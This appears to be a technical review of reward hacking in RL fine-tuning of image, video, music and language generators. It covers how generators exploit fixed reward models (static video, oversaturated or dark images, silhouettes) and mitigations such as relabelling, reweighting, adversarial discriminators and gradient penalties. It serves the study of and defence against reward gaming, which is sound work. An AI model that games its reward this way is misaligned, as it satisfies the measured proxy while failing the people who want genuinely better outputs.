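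In *AdaGen*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and updated rewards on still images. They left the generator's weights unchanged and trained a small network to choose its sampling settings, such as the noise level at each step. When the reward was FID or a pre-trained reward model, the scores rose but the pictures lacked quality or variety. A discriminator that kept learning from real images balanced quality and variety better. Sampling settings can change a picture only so much, so this result provides little evidence about whether the same reward would stay stable if the generator's weights were trained too.

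### The score gap as a warning sign

The average score of generated samples minus that of reference samples takes little compute to track during training. Under the fixed reward in *CoRe*, this gap grew from 0.115 to 0.199 and then to 0.241 as motion disappeared. With the final method, it stayed near zero. Mao and colleagues use the same comparison on still images to decide when to retrain PickScore.

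As with Adv-GRPO's trigger, a positive gap does not prove reward hacking. The video generator already outscored the dataset by 0.115 before it was trained against the reward, perhaps because its videos were better than those of the older generators. Whether the gap grows is therefore more informative than whether it is positive.

A gap near zero can also be misleading. The refitted head scored generated and reference videos at about 0.55 each while the generator with an absolute target was moving toward static output. Refitting keeps the gap small by design, so the gap can show that a generator has moved beyond the range where a fixed reward is reliable, but it may not show a failure in joint training. The overlap of generated and reference features under the final method is limited as evidence for a similar reason, because the kernel anchor trains those features to match.

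Khan and colleagues report a case where the gap behaved well, using still images and a fixed latent reward. They trained their reward model on 5,007 images generated by GPT-Image-1.5, each paired with its correct prompt and several altered ones. After GRPO training, they collected 200 images from each source that an AI judge considered fully correct, so that differences in score would reflect appearance.

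| Source of the pictures | Latent reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | 0.97 | 10.93 |
| Generator after training | 0.96 | 10.71 |
| Generator before training | 0.82 | 9.66 |

The gap between the generator's score and the references' score narrowed from −0.15 to −0.01, and HPSv3, which was not used in training, rose with the reward. The references came from a stronger generator, so the generator being trained had room for real improvement before its score matched theirs. But the references scored 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so it had almost no room to outscore them. Because of this limit, the gap would stay small even if the generator later began to exploit the reward, and only an outside measure such as HPSv3 could reveal the exploitation.

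## How can human judgements of new outputs correct the reward model?

An outside score such as HPSv3 can show that a generator has started to exploit its reward, but it doesn't repair the reward model. The most direct way to repair it is to pause training, have people compare the generator's current outputs, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and then resume.

In the example of saturated colour, the reward model learned from the original labels to add 0.2 points for each extra step of saturation. Suppose the generator now produces pictures with five or six extra steps, where people like the more vivid of two pictures 0.3 points less. They would choose it only 43% of the time, and about 350 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish that rate from an even split.

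A simple reward model trained only on the new labels may subtract 0.3 points for every step of saturation, and the generator will then produce duller images than people like. A more flexible reward model trained on both the old and new labels can learn that the bonus for saturation should rise and then fall. The generator can then restart from its original version and lose its progress, or continue from its current version and keep any damage. Frequent relabelling is expensive, but longer gaps between rounds give the generator more time to exploit a fixed reward model.

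### Four rounds with a language model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these choices on a language model with 410 million parameters (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). A "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. In each of four rounds, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. A much smaller reward model then learned from those preferences, and the language model trained against it for 6,000 steps. Nearly every setting ran with eight random seeds.

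| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All rounds, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or the latest round only | Keeping all labels worked best |
| Reward | Latest reward model, or a combination of all of them | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point | Original model, a partial return to it, or the latest model | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

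In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting version. By the fourth round, models that restarted each round kept a positive score at similar distances. The gap between the learned reward and the gold score narrowed from round to round. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every setting.

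Keeping the labels from every round also provides more of them, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 drawn from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, so most of the advantage seems to come from the number of labels, and only a little from including earlier outputs.

Models that continued from their latest version often failed to recover. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the models' answers, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model still produces. Starting from weights partway between the previous round's first and last gave steady gains on average but did not restore the worst-damaged runs. A developer who wants to continue from the latest version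 should therefore end each round before the damage is severe.

The gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so these experiments can't show what happens when the labellers are biased. If the gold model overrated some kind of bad answer, a model that learned to give such answers would have scored higher.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model without any new labels. They give more weight to the old comparisons that the current model would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the model that made the labelled outputs and $\pi_i$ is the current one, a comparison between a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$ gets the weight

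$$w = \frac{\pi_i(x_w)\,\pi_i(x_l)}{\pi_1(x_w)\,\pi_1(x_l)}$$

Suppose vivid pictures made up 20% of an image generator's outputs when people labelled them and now make up 60%. Each vivid picture then contributes a factor of 3 to the weight, and each other picture contributes a factor of 0.5.

| Pair | Both vivid | One vivid | Neither vivid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the old labels | 4% | 32% | 64% |
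| Weight | 9 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Share after weighting | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The weighted shares match those among pairs that the current generator would make. Reweighting helps if the reward model is too simple to be right about every kind of picture, because training then concentrates on the kinds the generator now makes. It also makes the result noisier, since 4% of the labels now carry more than a third of the total weight. If no labelled pair contains a picture with five extra steps of saturation, reweighting gives no information about how people would judge one.

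Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on language models that summarise online posts. The figures below are the percentages of summaries that a separate gold reward model scored higher than a reference summary.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 62.9 | 64.9 | 80.5 |
| Retrained on new outputs with synthetic labels | 57.1 | – | 72.8 |
| Reweighted, two stages | 71.4 | 78.6 | 87.7 |
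| Reweighted, three stages | 73.6 | 79.8 | 89.6 |

The method in the second row uses synthetic labels, so it resembles the self-labelled loop, and it did worse on summaries than a fixed reward model. The evidence is weak, because the result for Pythia 1B varied by almost ten points between runs, and on a chatbot task the same method beat the fixed reward model in one of two cases.

Reweighting may also explain only part of the improvement in the rows that use it, because the method also makes the latest model the new reference for the KL penalty after each stage. In a separate test with one run per setting, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The reweighting was also very slight. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the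 power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Ratios for whole texts can be far larger than a million, because they multiply the probabilities of every word.

Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining it after every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because their training algorithm uses a value network to predict rewards, and that network has to relearn each time the reward model changes. GRPO has no value network, so image developers who use it might be able to retrain more often.

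Neither team tested its findings on images. Reweighting would be hard to transfer to images because it requires the probability that the original model gave to each labelled output. Public preference datasets mix pictures from many generators, and a diffusion model needs a lot of computation to calculate the probability of a finished picture. A classifier trained to separate the old labelled pictures from current outputs could estimate the ratio, as a discriminator does, but Ackermann and colleagues did not try this.

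### What image developers report

Repeated relabelling is normal for commercial language models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Seedream 2.0* (2025), a technical report on ByteDance's image generator, gives the clearest account for images. The developers first trained the generator against their existing reward models. They then collected preference labels on its new outputs, trained a reward model that took account of the bad cases, and trained the generator further with it. They repeated this cycle, which they describe as more stable and easier to control than updating the reward models during training, though the report gives no measurements to support this.

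*Seedream 2.0* continued from the refined generator, the option that worked worst for Wolf and colleagues. It also tuned the learning rate carefully and averaged the generator's weights over time, which may have kept each round from doing lasting damage. Its labelled pictures came from several versions of the generator and from other models. This variety is useful because raters can't penalise garishness when both pictures are equally garish.

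Other developers rely on one large set of labels. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained their reward models on pictures from a pool of leading generators and describe no relabelling during reinforcement learning. When they trained the generator on all 40 denoising steps, reward hacking degraded its pictures within a few iterations. They slowed this by training on only some of the steps, mainly the noisiest, which determine the overall layout. In blind public votes, the final generator scored 1,193, up from 1,115 before reinforcement learning. One set of human labels can therefore support improvement if training is restrained enough.

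The Qwen team also compared two ways of collecting human judgements. Annotators scored each picture from 1 to 5 in one dataset and chose between two pictures in the other. The reward model trained on scores led to better-looking pictures, so the team adopted scores for all its reward models of this type. A score can also record that both pictures in a pair are garish. But the team shows only sample pictures as evidence, and annotators followed different instructions for the two datasets, so the label format may not be the only cause of the difference.

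Some teams replace most of the human labels. *Kandinsky 5.0* did this by ranking real images above generated ones. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a large multimodal model to score pictures from five generators. A language model first turned each prompt into a checklist, and the multimodal model checked the picture against it. The resulting dataset has 293,000 examples, while people scored only the 250 pictures used to test the reward model for image generation. Such labels need little enough human work to be collected in every round, but they reproduce any preferences the labelling model has.

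### A better question from 200 labelled images

ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' extra reward, needs far fewer human labels because it trains no network. People sort about 200 generated images into those with and without artifacts, and a program uses these labels to search for a better question to ask an existing multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

1. The program starts with a simple question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts.
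2. The model answers for every labelled image, and the program collects its mistakes.
3. A language model examines a sample of the mistakes and rewrites the question in several ways.
4. The program keeps the versions that best predict the human labels and repeats the process.

One finished version of the prompt contains instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate styles. The reward is the model's probability of answering "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

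ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, an accuracy of 0.80. It tied in 2 pairs and was wrong in 39. If the images that shaped the question overlap with the test pairs, that accuracy is too high. The training results below are more informative. GPT-4o graded the images, and the overall grade weights matching the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1.

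| Generator | Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2783 |
| | HPS | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.3587 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.3799 |
| | Object detector | 0.4100 | 0.4395 | 0.3293 |
| | Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.5550 | 0.5065 | 0.3821 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4685 |
| | HPS | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.4514 |
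| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.6605 | 0.5815 | 0.4881 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS made the pictures more realistic but lowered their aesthetics grade. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower grade to the loss of exaggerated colour. The runs with the object detector support this explanation, because ArtifactReward raised both the realism and aesthetics grades there, so it doesn't make pictures less attractive in general. With HPS, it probably removed some of the striking colour that HPS had rewarded and GPT-4o also graded highly. No people compared the final pictures, so it is unknown whether they would accept the lower aesthetics in exchange for more realism.

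ArtifactReward is still fixed during training. It misjudged about one test pair in five, and a long enough training run could produce images that exploit those errors. A developer could repeat the search with 200 images from the current generator, which would take much less work than collecting a new preference dataset.

### Checks for known exploits

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best checkpoint from a first training run and, based on these, chose garbled text and an unwanted photographic style as the targets for their two detectors.

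The text detector needs only the new picture, because garbled text is wrong by itself. Too much realism is harder to judge alone, so the other detector also looks at a picture that the frozen base model made for the same prompt. A multimodal model says which of the two looks more photographic, and sees them in both orders so that position doesn't decide the answer. If $z$ is a picture's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a violation and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

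$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

A faulty picture with a score of 1.2 therefore gets 0, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps that score. Each detector applies only when the fault it detects conflicts with the prompt. Adding this condition raised the win rate over the original generator from 55.9% to 63.5% with Ban and colleagues' own reward model, but made almost no difference with PickScore.

The model trained without the detectors clearly lost to the original generator on 204 of 1,000 prompts, and the model trained with them clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups. Ban and colleagues then averaged the weights of the two models. The averaged model had a win rate of 66.0%, compared with 64.2% for the model trained without the detectors. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

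Comparing outputs with those of the frozen base model gives the detector a fixed standard during training. A similar detector could identify the more saturated picture in each pair, but it would miss any garishness that the base model already had, and would flag a useful increase in colour if the base model's pictures were too dull.

When an exploit is easy to describe, developers may be able to remove it by changing how the scores combine. Zhao and colleagues first rewarded their generator only for following the prompt. For short prompts that just named objects, it learned to draw black silhouettes. They replaced the reward with

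$$R = I\,(0.4 + 0.6\,Q)$$

where $I$ is the score for following the prompt and $Q$ is the score for quality, both between 0 and 1. A perfect match with no visual quality now earns 0.4 instead of 1. A picture that scores 0.8 on both earns 0.70, so it beats the silhouette, which the old reward ranked higher. No new human labels were necessary, but someone had to notice the silhouettes first.

### Cost, delay and the raters' own taste

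Before collecting new labels, a developer can test whether the automatic judge still agrees with people. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) reports such a test for language models that write code for animations. Human evaluation took about 30 hours per model. People agreed with the AI judges on 100% of the original model's animations, 88.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 88.7% after reinforcement learning. Agreement fell before the judges' scores were used as a reward, so these figures are not evidence that the model had learned to exploit them. A fall during reinforcement learning would have been a reason to collect new labels.

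A generator also changes much faster than people can label its outputs. In the Qwen team's first attempt, the pictures degraded within a few iterations, too quickly for any annotation team to relabel outputs. Developers who relabel therefore still need a KL penalty, early stopping or another restraint to keep the generator's outputs similar to those labelled most recently.

More labels cannot correct a preference that the raters share with the reward model. In the running example, relabelling should stop the generator at two or three extra steps of saturation, where people like the pictures most. But if raters making quick comparisons favour four steps while people who look longer prefer one, new votes will lead the generator to four. Ban and colleagues found a related problem with their five million votes. When they trained only on the resulting preference score, the pictures kept their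 aesthetic quality but followed their prompts less and less well.

More specific instructions can help raters notice what they would otherwise overlook. The Qwen team's annotators gave one score for quality, which included colour balance, and another for fidelity, which covered structural errors and artificial-looking texture. Developers can also measure raters' taste directly by showing them a picture next to a more saturated copy. If raters choose the copy 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their new labels will give the extra saturation the same 0.2-point bonus as before.

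## What makes joint training of generator and reward model stable?

Developers who relabel between rounds keep the reward fixed for thousands of generator updates. While the reward is fixed, a small enough gradient step always raises the score, so the generator cannot end up back where it started. If the reward model also learns during training, each of its updates changes the scores, usually by lowering the score of the images the generator now produces. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a reward non-stationary. Training is then a game in the mathematical sense, because the best change to either network depends on the current state of the other, and the two may never converge.

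### Two numbers that chase each other

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced adversarial training to an example with two parameters, $\theta$ and $\psi$. In this example, the Dirac-GAN, all the reference data lie at 0, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any point $x$ the score $\psi x$. In the running example, $\theta$ could be how much more saturated the generator's pictures are than the references, and $\psi$ the bonus for each extra step of saturation. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the pictures match the references and extra saturation earns no bonus.

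With a step size of 0.1 and the simplest loss, one simultaneous update of both numbers is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - 0.1\,\theta$$

The generator moves toward higher scores, and the discriminator lowers the bonus for saturation while the pictures are too saturated. Together, these updates make the pair spiral outward, even though both rules look sensible. Squaring and adding the new values shows that $\theta^2+\psi^2$ grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step, so the distance from the resting point grows by a factor of about 1.005.

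A gradient penalty reverses this by penalizing a steep slope with the term $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. With a penalty strength of $\gamma = 1$, the second rule becomes $\psi \leftarrow \psi - 0.1\,\theta - 0.1\,\psi$. The distance is then multiplied by about 0.954 per step on average, so it halves roughly every 15 steps.

| Step | 0 | 16 | 32 | 47 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess saturation $\theta$, no penalty | 1.00 | −0.03 | −1.17 | −0.04 | 1.37 |
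| Colour bonus $\psi$, no penalty | 0.00 | −1.08 | 0.06 | 1.26 | 0.01 |
| Excess saturation $\theta$, with penalty | 1.00 | 0.32 | −0.19 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Colour bonus $\psi$, with penalty | 0.00 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Without the penalty, the generator almost matches the references at step 16. But the discriminator is marking colour down most heavily at that point, so the pictures then become too dull. When the discriminator stops marking colour down, the generator is 1.17 steps below the references.

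Updating the two numbers in turn instead of simultaneously stops them from spiraling outward, but they still circle in a closed loop. With ten discriminator updates for every generator update, the loop takes 20 rounds instead of 63 but gets no smaller. Mescheder and colleagues prove that alternating updates behave this way at any ratio, up to a limit beyond which the loop becomes unstable.

Scoring generated data relative to real data, as Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed, does not solve the problem by itself. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) shows that the relativistic loss produces the same circles and that it too needs a gradient penalty to converge. The relative target from *CoRe* does better in the two-number example, where it stops the generator at step 16 and keeps it within 0.03 of the references.

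For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove that gradient penalties make training converge if it starts close enough to a solution in which the generator reproduces the reference distribution exactly. A fine-tuned generator that imitates a much stronger one may have no such solution. In their image experiments, though, generators for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and for high-resolution faces trained stably with a penalty, whereas they soon collapsed onto a few outputs without one.

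### A discriminator that wins too easily

Training can also fail because the discriminator tells real images from generated ones too easily. In the original form of adversarial training, the generator minimises $\log(1-D)$, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the discriminator's raw score is $-D$. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.001 probability of being real, the derivative is 500 times smaller than at 0.5. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa et al., 2018) describes the extreme case, in which real and generated data do not overlap. The best discriminator then separates them perfectly, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

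In GRPO, the signal does not fade in this way, because it is divided by the spread of scores within each group. For example, the discriminator might be unsure about one group of four pictures and almost certain that every picture in another group of four is generated.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, discriminator unsure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
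| Score, discriminator almost certain | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| Advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Advantage without the division | −0.0003 | −0.0001 | +0.0001 | +0.0003 |

The order of the second group may be due only to chance. For instance, the DINO reward in Adv-GRPO scores a random selection of patches, so scoring the same picture twice gives slightly different results. The generator's updates are still full-sized, but their direction has little to do with quality. Using raw scores instead of probabilities would spread the second group over a range of about −8.5 to −7.1, but it would not make the order more meaningful.

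In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with fixed reward models and called it an "illusory advantage". Their generator drifted towards unnaturally dark pictures as its UnifiedReward score rose. To address this, they use a model to compare pictures in pairs and reward each picture with its win rate within the group. They report a gain of 5.84% on UniGenBench. But win rates do not remove the magnification. Four nearly identical pictures that the model ranks consistently have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give exactly the advantages in the table. The gain probably comes from more reliable rankings, which Wang and colleagues also expect pairwise comparison to produce.

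Dropping the division is simpler. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as true quality plus noise of size $\tau$. If true quality has a spread of $\sigma_q$ within the group, the noise in the advantage has the size

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\tau^2}}$$

With noise of 0.3, this is 0.29 when quality varies by 1 and 0.95 when it varies by only 0.1. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of outputs from language models trained on preference scores, but had little effect when the reward had no noise. He and colleagues likewise found that dropping the division made little difference in their GenEval experiments, where the reward followed a fixed rule. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also considers dropping the division, and suggests filtering out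 prompts whose images all score nearly the same.

Without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, an overconfident discriminator makes GRPO stall, which does less harm than a random walk. This protection is incomplete because Adam, the optimiser that many of these methods use, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. During a long run of tiny gradients, the updates gradually grow back towards their normal size.

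### Pacing the discriminator

A newly added discriminator head starts with random weights, so a generator trained on its first scores would learn from noise. A warm-up avoids this by training the discriminator alone first. Ma and colleagues do this for 25 steps, and *CoRe* does it for 200. A warm-up that is too long can make the discriminator overconfident before the generator's first update.

After the warm-up, the developer chooses how many discriminator updates to make per generator update. If there are too few, the generator can exploit an outdated reward, and if there are too many, the discriminator may become so confident that its scores carry no useful information. *CoRe* updates its reward head five to ten times per generator update, each time on freshly generated videos.

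Some methods use a trigger to decide when the reward model trains. Adv-GRPO retrains PickScore only when generated pictures outscore the references. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train language models with VARL, which rewards an answer for being correct and for resembling human work. After 20 warm-up steps, they train the discriminator only when its accuracy falls below a threshold. Such triggers keep the discriminator from getting further ahead of the generator, but they cannot undo a lead it already has. While the reward model isn't being updated, the generator trains against a fixed reward, with the usual risks.

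### Limiting what the discriminator can learn

Freezing most of a discriminator's network makes it harder for the discriminator to identify generated samples by harmless traces of the generator, because the small trainable head can only recombine existing features. Adv-GRPO's DINO reward works this way. VARL instead restricts the discriminator's input by hand. In its story-writing task, the discriminator receives a compressed description of each story instead of the text, so it cannot rely on formatting or on words the generator overuses. However, neither discriminator can penalise a defect that its features or descriptions leave out.

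*AdvDMD* (2026), a method for generators that need only a few denoising steps, attaches several small heads to different layers of a diffusion model and averages their outputs. Averaging should reduce the effect of any one layer's quirks on the reward.

For images, the gradient penalty from the two-number example becomes

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ref}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

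A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's score from changing steeply around the reference images. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) uses one in DRL, a method that trains a discriminator once on frozen DINOv2 features and then fine-tunes the generator for 3,000 steps with a KL penalty. Because the discriminator is fixed during fine-tuning, there is no feedback loop between the two models to stabilize, and the gradient penalty mainly smooths the reward. DRL also stops training the discriminator when its results on held-out images no longer improve, which limits overfitting.

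GRPO can cancel part of the benefit of a gradient penalty. The penalty stabilizes training by flattening the reward model's slope, so that the generator takes smaller steps near the references. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the size of the generator's step no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Suppose that $\theta$ moves by 0.1 at every step in the direction the reward model favours, whatever the size of $\psi$. Even with a penalty of strength 1, $\theta$ can keep swinging between about 0.5 above and 0.5 below the references, in a cycle of 20 steps. A lower learning rate for the generator would shrink the swing in proportion.

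Adding random noise to both real and generated data also weakens the discriminator, and Mescheder and colleagues show that this too makes the Dirac-GAN converge. *CoRe* and *AdvDMD* both score partly noisy samples, which may have a similar effect. But fixed noise does little if real and generated data are far apart. Peng and colleagues therefore use an information bottleneck, which passes each sample through a noisy encoder and caps the average information that gets through. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit, so a cap below one bit rules out perfect accuracy. The constraint strengthens automatically whenever the average exceeds the cap. In tests on image generation and on simulated humanoids that imitate recorded movements, the bottleneck improved on several earlier stabilising methods.

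Label smoothing limits the reward model's confidence by changing its training targets. If the target for a reference is 1, the loss keeps falling as the raw score rises. With a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a raw score of 2.9 and increases beyond it.

The formula that turns the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward also affects stability. With $-\log(1-D)$, an output of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and an output of 0.999 gives 6.9. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself, which never exceeds 1, because rare but very large rewards make policy gradients noisy.

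### Forgetting and averaging

If a generator has moved from garish pictures to dull ones, a discriminator that learns only from the latest outputs can stop penalising garish ones, and the generator can return to them. Damani and colleagues guard against this by storing older outputs in a replay buffer and mixing them into the discriminator's training data. Replay works only if the discriminator is flexible enough to reject both extremes. The Dirac-GAN's discriminator cannot do that because it has only a single slope, and training it on old outputs would only delay its response and make the spiral worse.

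As a safeguard, Ma and colleagues include expert images in the generator's updates and treat them as perfect outputs, so part of the training signal does not depend on the discriminator's current scores.

Averaging the generator's weights over recent steps helps with circling but not with steady drift. *CoRe* uses a moving average in which each new step counts for 1%. This would reduce the swing of a generator that circles the references every 63 steps to about a tenth, but if the generator drifted steadily in one direction, the average would just give its weights from about 100 steps earlier. Averaging only slowed the loss of motion in *CoRe*, so that loss looks more like drift. *CoRe* also describes averaging as an evaluation step, so it would not have changed the path of the generator in training.

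### A music study with a two-phase schedule

The fullest account of a schedule that adapts during training comes from research on music generation. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without seeing the notes to come, in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (presented at ICLR 2026). Earlier models of this kind earned their reward for harmony by repeating a few simple chords. Generative adversarial post-training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that learns to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs.

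The reward is the sum of a harmony score, rule-based penalties and the adversarial reward $-\log(1-D)$. Training lasts for 1,000 updates and has two phases:

1. For the first 200 updates of the chord model, the discriminator learns once for every five.
2. After that, it learns only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three updates, exceeds 1.0.

A sequence earns a reward of 1.0 when the discriminator rates it 63% likely to be real. If the model's chords were indistinguishable from real ones, an ideal discriminator would rate them 50%, and the reward would be 0.69, too low to trigger a discriminator update. The discriminator is therefore updated only after it has begun to misclassify the model's chords as real. Wu and colleagues updated it 40 times in the first phase and 27 times in the second, or about once for every 30 updates of the chord model. They also applied label smoothing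 of 0.1.

In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns. The unseen songs come from a collection the chord model had not trained on.

| | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen songs | Diversity, unseen songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |
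| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords (earlier system) | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without the discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with the discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without lowering harmony. Over three random seeds, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a difference several times the variation between seeds. The gain in harmony was only about as large as the variation between seeds. The runs labelled GRPO used a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so they avoid the magnification described above.

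Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. Each musician played a fixed melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. GAPT had the highest average ratings for how quickly it adapted, how much control the musicians felt, and how well the chords fitted the melody. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for the first two but not the third. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept giving them the same two chords.

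The ratings do not isolate the discriminator's effect, because ReaLchords also had less training data and lacked a term that encourages varied output. The musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator. In the automatic tests, that version was about as repetitive as ReaLchords, so the discriminator probably explains much of the difference.

In other tests, doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase diversity. Removing the rule-based penalties led the model to produce invalid chord sequences, even though the reward still included the discriminator. The adversarial reward cannot fall below zero, so a model that ignores it loses only about a point, and the trigger does not fire when the reward is low. When the discriminator was given the melody as well as the chords, diversity fell to 23.5, possibly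 because the discriminator could then memorise particular songs.

Wu and colleagues varied the weights of the rewards, the learning algorithm and the discriminator's input, but not the schedule, so their results support using a discriminator more strongly than they support the two phases. The slow pace did visibly help the value network that GAPT's main version uses to predict rewards. Ackermann and colleagues suspected that such networks predict poorly when the reward changes often, but with GAPT the predictions followed the adversarial reward closely.

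### Why 10:1 and 1:5 can both work

Published schedules differ widely, even between two versions of the same method.

| Method | Medium | Warm-up | Reward-model updates during generator training | Part of the reward model that learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-GRPO, PickScore | Images | None described | Only when outputs outscore references | Last two layers of the vision network |
| Adv-GRPO, DINO | Images | None described | 10 per generator update | Small head on frozen features |
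| FAIL | Images | 25 steps | 1 per round | Language part of Qwen3-VL and a head, in most runs |
| DRL | Images | Up to 10,000 steps | None | Classifier on frozen features |
| CoRe | Video | 200 steps | 10 per generator update | Small head on the generator's own features |
| GAPT | Music | 1 per 5 generator updates, for 200 steps | Only when the average adversarial reward exceeds 1.0 | Whole network |
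| VARL | Language | 20 steps | Only when accuracy falls below a threshold | A copy of the language model with an added head |

The ratio of updates is a poor measure of how fast a discriminator learns relative to its generator. In GAPT, the discriminator is a whole network about the same size as the chord model, and its peak learning rate is 180 times as high. It gets one update for every five of the chord model's, so its learning rate multiplied by its number of updates is still 36 times as high. The same calculation gives 15 for *CoRe* and only about 3 for Adv-GRPO's DINO reward, if the generator's learning rate was the same as with PickScore. These ratios don't measure speed directly, because the networks differ in size and Mao and colleagues train only a small set of added weights in the generator, but they do show that the schedule with the fewest discriminator updates need not have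 the slowest discriminator.

The best ratio of discriminator to generator updates also depends on how much the discriminator can learn. A small head on frozen features soon reaches the best separation those features allow, and further updates change little, so ten updates keep the reward current without making the head overconfident. Extra updates are more dangerous when the whole network is trained, because it can go on to memorise its examples. The ratio also depends on how fast the generator changes, since a generator trained at a higher learning rate needs a discriminator that adapts faster.

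### A steady reward curve can hide unsteady pictures

With a fixed reward model, a rising curve at least shows that the generator is doing better on the same test. If the reward model keeps learning, the test changes, so a score of 0.6 may describe pictures of very different quality early and late in training. In the Dirac-GAN without the penalty, for example, the generator's score $\psi\theta$ stays within 0.07 of zero at every step listed in the first table, whether the pictures nearly match the references or are more than a full step too dull or too vivid.

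Triggers also make reward curves harder to interpret, because they hold the score near a set level. In GAPT, the discriminator starts learning whenever the average adversarial reward rises above 1.0, which tends to bring the reward back down. A flat curve then shows that the trigger is working but gives little evidence about the quality of the music. With the DINO reward in Adv-GRPO, the curve rose steadily and levelled off within about 1,000 steps. This could have happened because the pictures improved or because the head had reached the limit of its features, and only the human comparisons show that the pictures improved.

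Developers can detect circling by saving copies of the discriminator and using an old copy to score new outputs. In the two-number example, the discriminator saved at step 16 gives the generator's output from that step a score of 0.03 and its output from step 63 a score of −1.48. The drop shows that the generator has gone back to oversaturated pictures. If the generator were really improving, its new outputs would usually still score well with older copies. However, if all the copies use the same frozen features, none of them can detect a defect that those features do not encode.
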